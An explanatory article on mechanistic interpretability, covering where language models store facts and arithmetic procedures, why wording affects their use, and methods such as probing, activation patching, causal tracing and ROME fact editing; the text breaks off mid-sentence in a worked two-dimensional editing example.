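# Where language models store procedures, and why wording changes whether they are used

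## Facts, procedures and the form of a question

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "44 + 22 =" with "66". The first answer depends on a fact and the second on a procedure for adding numbers, but the model produces both using the same fixed set of numerical parameters, learned from a very large body of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. They study where the parameters store such facts and procedures, and what causes the model to use them.

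The sum 44 + 22 can also be written in words (forty-four plus twenty-two), as a word problem (Ana has 44 stamps and buys 22 more; how many does she have?) or as Python code (print(44 + 22)). A person who can read all four forms has to learn addition only once, but a language model can do much worse in one form than in another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 models given the same additions and subtractions in digits and in English words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits and 36.4% in words. Plain digits are not always the easiest form. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), Llama-3-8B solved more multiplications when they were written as Python code than as bare symbols.

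The computation is the same each time. A model that fails when the numbers are written as words may have no working method for such sums, or it may have a method that the words do not trigger. Most of the evidence comes from open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer). A larger model, or one allowed to rewrite "forty-four" as "44" before adding, may behave differently.

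### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the design by following a single token through it. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The Llama 3 models have one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "44 + 22 =" is four tokens, while the same sum in words usually takes more. The model therefore receives different tokens depending on how a problem is written.

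The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector kept at that token's position. Each layer has two parts, and both read from the stream and add their output to it without erasing what was there, so results accumulate from layer to layer.

One part consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector at each position it can draw on. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies. This lets information from "Golden Gate" reach the position of "Bridge".

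The other part is the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which transforms one position at a time. Its hidden units are called neurons. Leaving out some details that vary between models, Naganna and colleagues write its output as

y = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector that the layer reads, kᵢ is the pattern neuron i responds to, σ is a nonlinear function that, roughly, filters out weak matches, and vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the stream when active. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, this simple mechanism recalls a fact when a neuron becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge and its outgoing connections add "in San Francisco".

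After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced short sums through Llama-3-8B. A few attention heads copied information about the two numbers and the operator to the position of the "=" sign, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model raised the score of the right answer.

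The patterns kᵢ and the outputs vᵢ are weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. The value σ(x · kᵢ) is an activation, which exists only while the model processes a particular prompt. Anything a model keeps from one prompt to the next must be stored in its weights, though many experiments measure activations.

### Facts and procedures

*Evaluating and Understanding Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Language Models* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, applies an old distinction to language models. Declarative knowledge is "knowing that", the recall and use of factual information, and procedural knowledge is "knowing how", the ability to perform a task. In this field, a fact is a stored association of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. A procedure is a way of computing an answer that applies to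 many inputs, such as addition or forming antonyms. A sound method of addition works on pairs of numbers that never appeared in training, whereas knowing the capital of France doesn't help with finding the capital of Peru.

The line between facts and procedures is not sharp. One can compute 7 times 8, but schoolchildren learn the answer by heart. By the end of second grade, they solve 60–90% of single-digit multiplications from memory, according to *The Contribution of Numerical Magnitude Comparison and Phonological Processing to Individual Differences*. Small additions are harder to classify. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* lists three ways to solve 5 + 7: remembering the answer, adding 2 to 5 + 5, and counting up from 5. Psychologists still dispute which one adults use. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, Thevenot and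 Barrouillet (2020) defend the theory that adults may count very fast, against colleagues who hold that adults remember the answer.

A correct answer from a language model is just as ambiguous. A model could easily store the hundred products of single digits as separate facts. There are about half a million ordered pairs of whole numbers whose sum is below 1,000. A network with billions of parameters might be able to store all of those sums too, but that would be a wasteful way to learn addition.

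Capital cities blur the line from the other side. Each capital is a separate fact, but "capital of" can also work as a lookup rule that covers all of them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one simple formula could stand in for the model's own computation across a whole relation:

o ≈ Ws + b

In this formula, s is the model's internal vector for the subject, o is the vector from which it produces the object, and W and b are fixed for each relation. They estimated W and b from eight examples and applied the result to other subjects. For almost half of 47 relations, the formula gave the same answer as the model (GPT-J) more than 60% of the time. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B. The formula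 matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals, but only 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. These figures may be somewhat too high, since the researchers chose the method's settings using the same subjects they scored it on.

The model seems to recall capitals rather than compute them as it computes sums. Rohweder and colleagues also built a readout of what the model is ready to produce about an entity when the prompt names no relation, as in "France is known for". The higher this readout ranked the model's eventual answers for a relation, the better the formula tended to fit that relation (a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations). This suggests that the vector for France already carries "Paris" before the prompt mentions capitals. If so, the formula is a common way of reading out facts that the model must still have learned country by country.

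Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, describe a continuum rather than two categories, with word-for-word recitation of training text at one end, logical reasoning at the other, and factual recall and arithmetic in between.

### Three senses of "stored"

Researchers who say that a model stores something in a certain place may mean any of three things, each supported by a different kind of experiment.

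In the weakest sense, a model contains any information that can be decoded from its activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear classifier, known as a probe, to read the answer to a sum from the residual stream of Llama-3-8B. At the final position, the probe was highly accurate from layer 16 onwards. But a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, and the "66" decoded here may have been calculated a moment earlier rather than stored.

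A stronger claim is that the behaviour needs a particular component. Ablation tests this by switching the component off and measuring how much performance drops. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for attention heads and neurons that a model needs for one fact in one type of question. For the official languages of countries, switching these off in OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on the targeted questions by 29% to 89%, with little effect on other questions. But a component can be necessary without storing the relevant knowledge. For example, an attention head that carries "44" to the "=" sign is necessary for the sum but may store nothing about addition.

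The third sense is that changing certain weights changes the behaviour. Merullo and colleagues edited three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2-7B, removing the directions in the weights that have little effect on the model's error averaged over a large sample of text. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning but only 66–74% on mathematics. In one school problem it wrote out the same reasoning as before, as far as 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260. So those weights matter for arithmetic, but the edit does not show what they contain. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised sums or whether precise calculation relies on narrowly used parts of the weights.

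### Storage, retrieval and the prompt

A model can store information in its weights but fail to retrieve it, or use it in its output, for a given prompt. Hernandez and colleagues applied their formula for a relation at each layer of a model and found that it can reveal an attribute of the subject even when the model does not output that attribute. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Likewise, when a model gets a sum wrong in words but right in digits, the wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks the procedure.

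A model can draw on parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights, or on information in the prompt. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, normally tests parametric knowledge, but it tests reading when the relevant Wikipedia page is added to the prompt. After the edit by Merullo and colleagues, models kept 74–86% of their score on questions without a source text and 93–99% on questions with one, so the two abilities do not depend equally on the same weights. Arithmetic uses both, since the model must apply a method stored in its weights to numbers in the prompt.

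Experiments that compare recall with reasoning are hard to interpret if they ignore whether the facts come from the model's weights or from the prompt. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) argue that recall and reasoning use partly separate circuits, because disabling one set of components cut recall by 15% and barely affected reasoning, while disabling another did roughly the reverse. One sample recall question is "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Only the reasoning prompt supplies its facts, so the separation might reflect where the model gets the facts as much as whether it is recalling or reasoning. The test also used only 30 questions of each kind and one model with 7 billion parameters,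 and a 15% drop on 30 questions is at most four or five answers.

### Form and internal representation

The form of a problem is its wording, notation, language or question format. Rewriting 44 as forty-four changes the notation but not the task. Changing the question format also changes the operation required. "What is the capital of France?" requires naming a city, a multiple-choice version requires selecting an option, and a true/false version requires judging a statement. A well-designed database would use the same entry to answer all three, and Elhelo and colleagues test language models against that standard.

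A representation is a pattern of activation inside the model that stands for something. Many forms can lead to the same representation. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the best-known case, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. A single direction in the model's activations responded to the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input named it, described it or showed it in a picture, and did so in several languages. The direction also affected behaviour. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

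That result concerns an object, so it doesn't show that procedures work the same way. A model might map "44" and "forty-four" to the same internal number, while the surrounding words still fail to trigger the addition.

### Four views

Four accounts of how models store and retrieve what they have learned run through the research.

- On the view of feed-forward layers as an addressable memory, each neuron pairs a pattern with a content, and an input retrieves the content when it matches the pattern.
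- On the shared-circuit view, a model has one circuit for a procedure such as addition, and an internal task representation, which says which task to perform without containing the answer, calls that circuit whatever the form of the problem.
- Nikankin and colleagues hold that there is no single method of addition to call, only a "bag of heuristics": many neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and whose small contributions add up to the answer.
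- Elhelo and colleagues argue that a model encodes the same fact separately for different question formats, in different parameters.

The accounts overlap. Nikankin and colleagues describe their narrow rules as entries in a feed-forward memory, and Naganna and colleagues report that many of the same rule neurons serve symbols, word problems and code, which makes the narrow rules similar to a shared circuit. The accounts differ on what a located component holds and whether an edit made in one wording should carry over to others. They also explain failures like the one on "forty-four plus twenty-two" differently. If every form of the sum runs through one circuit, the method is probably present but the wording did not activate it. If the model learned separate machinery for separate forms, the machinery for sums written in words may be poor or missing, and the explanation has to come from how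 sums were written in the training text.

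## How researchers locate a computation inside a model

The four views disagree about what happens inside a model, so testing them requires connecting a behaviour to particular components. Some methods only read a model's activations while it processes a prompt. Others change the activations and measure how the output changes, which is the only way to show that a component contributes to an answer. Most of these experiments score a single token or a short answer, so their results apply most directly to models that answer without written reasoning.

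### Probes and the logit lens

Researchers train a linear probe on many prompts with known labels, such as the answers to sums. From the activation vector h at one layer and token position, it gives each possible label c the score

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

where training sets the weights w_c and the constant b_c. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the activations contain enough information to work out the label.

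The trouble is that the probe may do the working out. A sufficiently powerful classifier can recover anything that follows from the input, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out. Given activations that encode 44, 22 and a plus sign, such a probe could learn to add and produce 66 even if the model never did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels, which it could predict only by memorising them. They then calculated

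selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. Non-linear probes with commonly used settings had very low selectivity, so high accuracy from one is weaker evidence that the model represents the property. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a non-linear form or at another position.

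The logit lens needs no labels or training. It takes the model's last step, which produces a score, or logit, for each token, and applies it early, to the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the stream into vocabulary scores. The result is what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. If "66" first gets the highest score after layer 20, the answer is readable as a word by that point.

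Logit lens readings from early layers are unreliable because those layers may encode information differently from the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) also reports that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. The paper's tuned lens applies a learned correction to each layer, which brings the readings closer to the model's final output. But even a good reading shows only that information is present. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, therefore treats the logit lens as a sign of what researchers can decode, not as direct causal evidence.

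### Ablation

To ablate component i, a researcher replaces its activation with a fixed value. For some measure of performance M, such as the logit of the right answer,

effect of i = M(normal run) − M(run with i replaced)

A large effect means that the component is necessary for the behaviour on those prompts.

The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every prompt and later layers rely on that constant. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0, will disrupt the model even though the neuron carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation, which sets the activation to its average over a dataset, will change almost nothing. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either replacement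 can put the model into states that ordinary text would not produce.

Ablation also doesn't show what a component contributes. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model has to detect that the text is in English, is about the Colosseum and states a location. Removing a component that handles any of these could make the answer wrong.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective, because it compares two prompts that differ in a chosen respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

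1. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run shifts towards "Paris", the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. A common measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers usually rescale it:

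recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch. The recovery is (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference between the runs. A component with no effect would have a recovery of 0, and one that fully restored the clean result would have a recovery of 1.

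The same patch scores differently on other measures. If Paris and Rome were the only possible answers, these logit differences would put the probability of Paris at 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 92% after the patch. The recovery is then 0.93 when measured in probability, and complete when measured by whether Paris ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, because components add to logits roughly linearly. Probabilities are less regular, since adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. But a patch that only lowers the wrong answer's logit also improves the logit difference, so they advise checking each logit separately.

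Researchers can copy clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, or copy corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They typically repeat the patch for every layer, head or token position of interest. They can also use path patching, which lets a patch affect only one later component, to find which components feed into which.

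A patch can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Swapping in an Italian version locates where the model tracks the language. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates where it handles the landmark, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates where it chooses the attribute. Similarly, comparing 44 + 22 with 44 − 22 traces the operator, while comparing 44 + 22 with 51 + 22 traces the first number. Components that do the same thing for both prompts will not show up, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

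### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of denoising to study facts. In causal tracing, random noise takes the place of a second prompt. The researcher runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves the activations. The next run adds noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". A third run keeps the noise but restores the saved activation v at one layer and position. For a fact with subject s, relation r and object o,

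tracing effect = P(o | noised s, r, restored v) − P(o | noised s, r)

In this example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors and repeated each test with ten noise samples. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then measured how much of this loss they could reverse by restoring each activation. Their results became important evidence for the view that feed-forward layers act as a memory.

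A large tracing effect shows that the restored activation carries enough information about the subject to partly recover the answer, but not that its layer stores the fact. An activation saved at layer 15 already reflects what every earlier layer computed in the clean run, so restoring it also restores the results of those computations.

The size of the effect depends on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the feed-forward experiments on GPT-2 XL and found that adding noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping the subject for a similar one. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and recommend swaps where possible. Researchers also often restore several neighbouring layers at once. In one set of tests, this gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of restoring the same layers one at a time, so a peak should be attributed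 to the group of layers rather than to the middle one.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching requires a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. If a is a component's activation in the run to patch and a′ is its value in the other run, then

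M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

with the gradient taken at a. The estimate multiplies how far the activation would move by how steeply the performance measure changes at the starting point. It would be exact if the measure changed along a straight line.

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect with a straight line, so it fails when the true relationship is curved. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens when an attention head is saturated, already giving nearly all its attention to one position. Suppose that its attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and that a patch would move z from 6 to −1. The weight would fall by 0.73, from 0.998 to 0.269. But the curve is almost flat at z = 6, so the estimated fall is only 0.017, about 42 times too small. The method can also miss a component that raises the answer's score directly but lowers it through later layers. If the two effects nearly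 cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make an important component look irrelevant. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) also point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that every component scores zero where the gradient is exactly zero.

These errors can be large. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), although across three tasks their method recovered known circuits better overall than a slower method based on exact patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested models of up to 9 billion parameters and measured the average error for the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 20% on a task of choosing between two names, but 53% on factual recall. They traced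 most of the error to the way later layers respond to a patch. Adding a second-order term to account for this curvature,

½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, cut the error on names to 8% but the error on facts only to 51%.

Researchers use attribution patching to estimate each component's effect and draw up a shortlist, then patch the shortlisted components exactly. Exact patching removes false positives, but it can't recover important components left off the shortlist. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it.

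De Varda and colleagues followed this sequence for arithmetic. They compared each sum with its sign-flipped version, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22, and scored every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the prompt. They measured how much the model favoured its own answer to the first prompt over its own answer to the second. Using the model's answers instead of the correct ones let them study formats in which the model was usually wrong. They defined the numeric circuit as the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores, then used exact patching on those neurons in all 13 models, with randomly chosen neurons as a control.

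### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity and faithfulness

The tests behind these methods establish different properties:

- A component is necessary if the behaviour fails when a researcher removes or corrupts it.
- It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings back the behaviour in a corrupted run.
- It is specific if intervening on it changes the target behaviour but leaves others alone.
- A circuit is faithful if it preserves the full model's performance when everything outside it is ablated.

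Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show that a component can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron activates only if both words are present and raises the score of "Prize". The neuron is both necessary and sufficient, but the head is only necessary. Replacing the head's output with its output on two random words removes the answer. Inserting its original output into a run on the random words doesn't produce the answer, because "Peace" is still missing.

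If the corrupted prompt instead replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head brings back "Prize", because "Peace" is already there, so the same head counts as sufficient. If the model had two such heads and needed only one, each would be sufficient but neither would be necessary. Real models have similar redundancy, because backup heads take over part of the work when a researcher ablates the main ones. Testing components one at a time can therefore miss some of the ways they work together, a limit that *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses mathematically.

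A component can be necessary for a computation without being specific to it. For example, an attention head that carries "44" to the "=" sign may be necessary for 44 + 22, but it is not specific to addition if 44 − 22 also depends on it.

Faithfulness applies to a whole circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, calculate it as

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(empty)) / (M(full model) − M(empty))

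M is again a logit difference. To compute M(circuit), researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt. For M(empty), they replace the circuit's own activations too. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. Scores above 1 are possible because some components make the right answer less likely, so leaving them out helps. A highly faithful circuit can still include unnecessary parts or combine more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues found circuits that were faithful to two tasks because they combined parts of a separate circuit for each.

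### Learned masks

Instead of scoring components one by one, Elhelo and colleagues searched for a set that passes several tests together. They gave every neuron and attention head a mask value of 0 (switched off) or 1 (left alone), and used gradient-based training to find the mask that minimises

L = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + β L_spar

The necessity term, L_nec, is (p − τ)², where p is the probability of the right answer with the selected components switched off and τ is the level expected from guessing, which is 0 for open questions, 0.25 for four-option questions and 0.5 for true/false questions. To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the subject with a placeholder, so that "France" became "xx", and patched in the selected components' activations from the original prompt. L_suff penalises any gap between the resulting probability and the original one. L_spec penalises changes to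 other facts in the same question format and to the same fact in other formats. L_spar penalises the number of components selected, with a weight β of 10.

Gradients need continuous values, so training adjusts a continuous score for each component and rounds it to 0 or 1 when applying the mask. The researchers trained each mask on five wordings of a question and tested it on two others to catch masks that work only on the training wordings.

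A successful mask shows that a small set of components with these properties exists. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how many other sets would also work, or that this one contains the whole fact. The search also rewards specificity directly, so it is designed to find separation between question formats.

### Token position, circuit size and overlap

The choice of tokens to corrupt can determine which components researchers find. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". An earlier study had identified three main heads that copy the name into the output. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three when they corrupted the second "John", but they found all three with almost every version of the method when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary".

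The components researchers find also depend on which token positions they examine. De Varda and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token, just before the model answers. Their circuits therefore leave out any computation done at earlier positions, such as combining the tokens of "forty-four" into one number.

Researchers must also decide how large a circuit to keep. Component scores usually have no natural cut-off, and adding components tends to recover more of the model's performance. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit that recovers 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than one that recovers 90% with 10%. De Varda and colleagues kept the top 1% of neurons, while Rai and colleagues reported results for the top 5% of connections between components.

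Circuit size also affects comparisons between circuits. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have 100 neurons each and share 25, they contain 175 different neurons in total, so their overlap is 25/175, or 0.14, even though each shares a quarter of its neurons with the other. The overlap expected by chance grows with circuit size. It is about 0.005 for two random selections of 1% of a model's neurons, 0.026 for selections of 5%, and 0.33 for selections of half. An overlap of 0.14 is therefore nearly thirty times the chance level for circuits of 1%, but well below it for circuits of half the model. Random selection is a lenient baseline, however, because some components matter whatever the task. In GPT-2, for example, the first feed-forward layer strongly affects the output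 on any prompt.

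## The view that feed-forward layers are an addressable memory

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they are an obvious place to look for what a model has learned. Some researchers think each layer works like a memory with addresses, so it should be possible to find the entry for a fact, read it and overwrite it.

### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the view its standard form. Leaving out constant terms, they wrote a layer as

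FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

This equals the sum over neurons Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ, where kᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th rows of the weight matrices K and V. They read each kᵢ as a key, which acts as an address, and each vᵢ as the value stored there. The activation f(x · kᵢ) is the coefficient that scales the value, and in the model they studied it is zero whenever x · kᵢ is negative. The formula is almost the same as the one for the "neural memory" Sukhbaatar and colleagues designed in 2015. That memory rescales its coefficients to add up to 1, but a feed-forward layer does not, so it can return many entries strongly or almost nothing.

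*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear transformation can count as an associative memory. The algebra alone is therefore not evidence that the layer stores facts, and the evidence has to come from what the keys match and what the values contain.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each neuron, they computed the coefficient for every sentence in the training text, cut off after each word in turn. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the 25 fragments with the highest coefficients. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the fragments. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial. For example, one neuron's key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes". Patterns based on meaning were more common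 from layer 10 upwards, and a key in layer 16 matched text about television shows that had no obvious wording in common. A paraphrase could easily fail to match a superficial key but still match one based on meaning.

To read the values, they multiplied each vᵢ by the model's vocabulary matrix, as the logit lens does, and took the top-ranked token. They compared it with the token that followed the key's strongest training example. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, against 0.0004% for a random guess. So some neurons pair a pattern with its likely continuation, although most showed no such pairing in this test. For example, the top-ranked token for one value in layer 15 was "part", which was the next word in 92% of its key's top 50 examples, such as "owing in large part".

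A layer's output is usually a blend of hundreds of entries rather than a single one. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any individual neuron.

### Recall in three steps

Predicting the next word of a Wikipedia sentence doesn't always require a fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts that do, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. They describe recall as three steps:

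1. At the last token of the subject ("Music"), early feed-forward layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the residual stream.
2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's position.

The researchers inferred the order of these steps by blocking the last token's attention to chosen positions, across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

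To study enrichment at the subject, they applied the logit lens there and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the average of the subject's initial token vectors, it was 4.1% for GPT-2 and 11.5% for GPT-J, so most of these attributes must come from elsewhere in the model. The researchers switched off the feed-forward or attention updates in ten consecutive layers at a time and found that the early feed-forward layers were the main source. However, the measure counts related words rather than correct facts.

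The third step complicates the claim that feed-forward layers are the memory. Attention heads did the extraction in about 70% of predictions, and their own weights often contained links between subjects and attributes, so some of the knowledge may lie in attention. The balance also differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, while attention holds more of the factual associations in models based on Qwen, a family of open models.

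### Overwriting a fact

If feed-forward layers store facts at addresses, a researcher should be able to change one fact without retraining the model. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), an early attempt, looked for individual neurons that express a given fact in fill-in-the-blank sentences. Suppressing or amplifying these neurons changed how strongly the model expressed the fact, and two preliminary case studies used them to update or erase knowledge. The paper left open whether a model could use this knowledge more generally, such as for reasoning.

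In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. Apart from the position just before the answer, the most effective place to restore information about the subject was the subject's last token in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream there in layer 15 of GPT-2 XL recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points that noise had removed from the probability of the right answer. Restoring feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

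They then repeated the test while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers helped about as much as before. This suggests that the middle feed-forward layers turn information that identifies the subject into information about it. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of these layers could hold any fact, and tested this by writing new facts into a single layer. Hase and colleagues later found that tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit.

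Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, defines keys and values differently from the neuron-by-neuron account. A key k is now the list of all the neurons' activations at the subject's last token, and a value v is the layer's whole output. The memory is the matrix W that converts one into the other. Suppose the columns of K are the keys that occur in ordinary text and the columns of V are the matching values. ROME assumes that W is the best fit to WK ≈ V, and looks for an edited matrix Ŵ that will

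minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The condition makes the new key k\* return exactly the new value v\*, and the rest keeps errors on existing entries as small as possible.

The solution takes a few lines. Let C = KKᵀ. Because W is the best fit without the condition, WC = VKᵀ. With the condition, the equation gains one term, ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, where the vector Λ is whatever is needed to make the condition hold. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives

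Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

and requiring Ŵk\* = v\* gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The change to W is rank-one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. The edit can therefore only add a multiple of the vector Λ to the layer's output, whatever the input.

Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. To find k\*, they put the subject after 50 short random texts and averaged the activations, so that the key would not depend on one context. They used gradient descent to find v\*, a layer output that made the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions after "[subject] is a". A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence of how the layer contributed to the original answer, because the search can find an output that later layers will turn into the new answer even if the layer had not supplied the original in the same way.

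### A two-dimensional example

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the edit works. Suppose that a memory holds two facts:

| Subject | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0), meaning Seattle |
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1) | (0, 1), meaning Paris |

The matrix W that returns both values has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). An edit that changes the Space Needle's stored location to Paris uses k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1).

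The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over the two keys. It has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Therefore C⁻¹k\* = (1, −1), and its product with k\* is 1. The old value differs from the new one by

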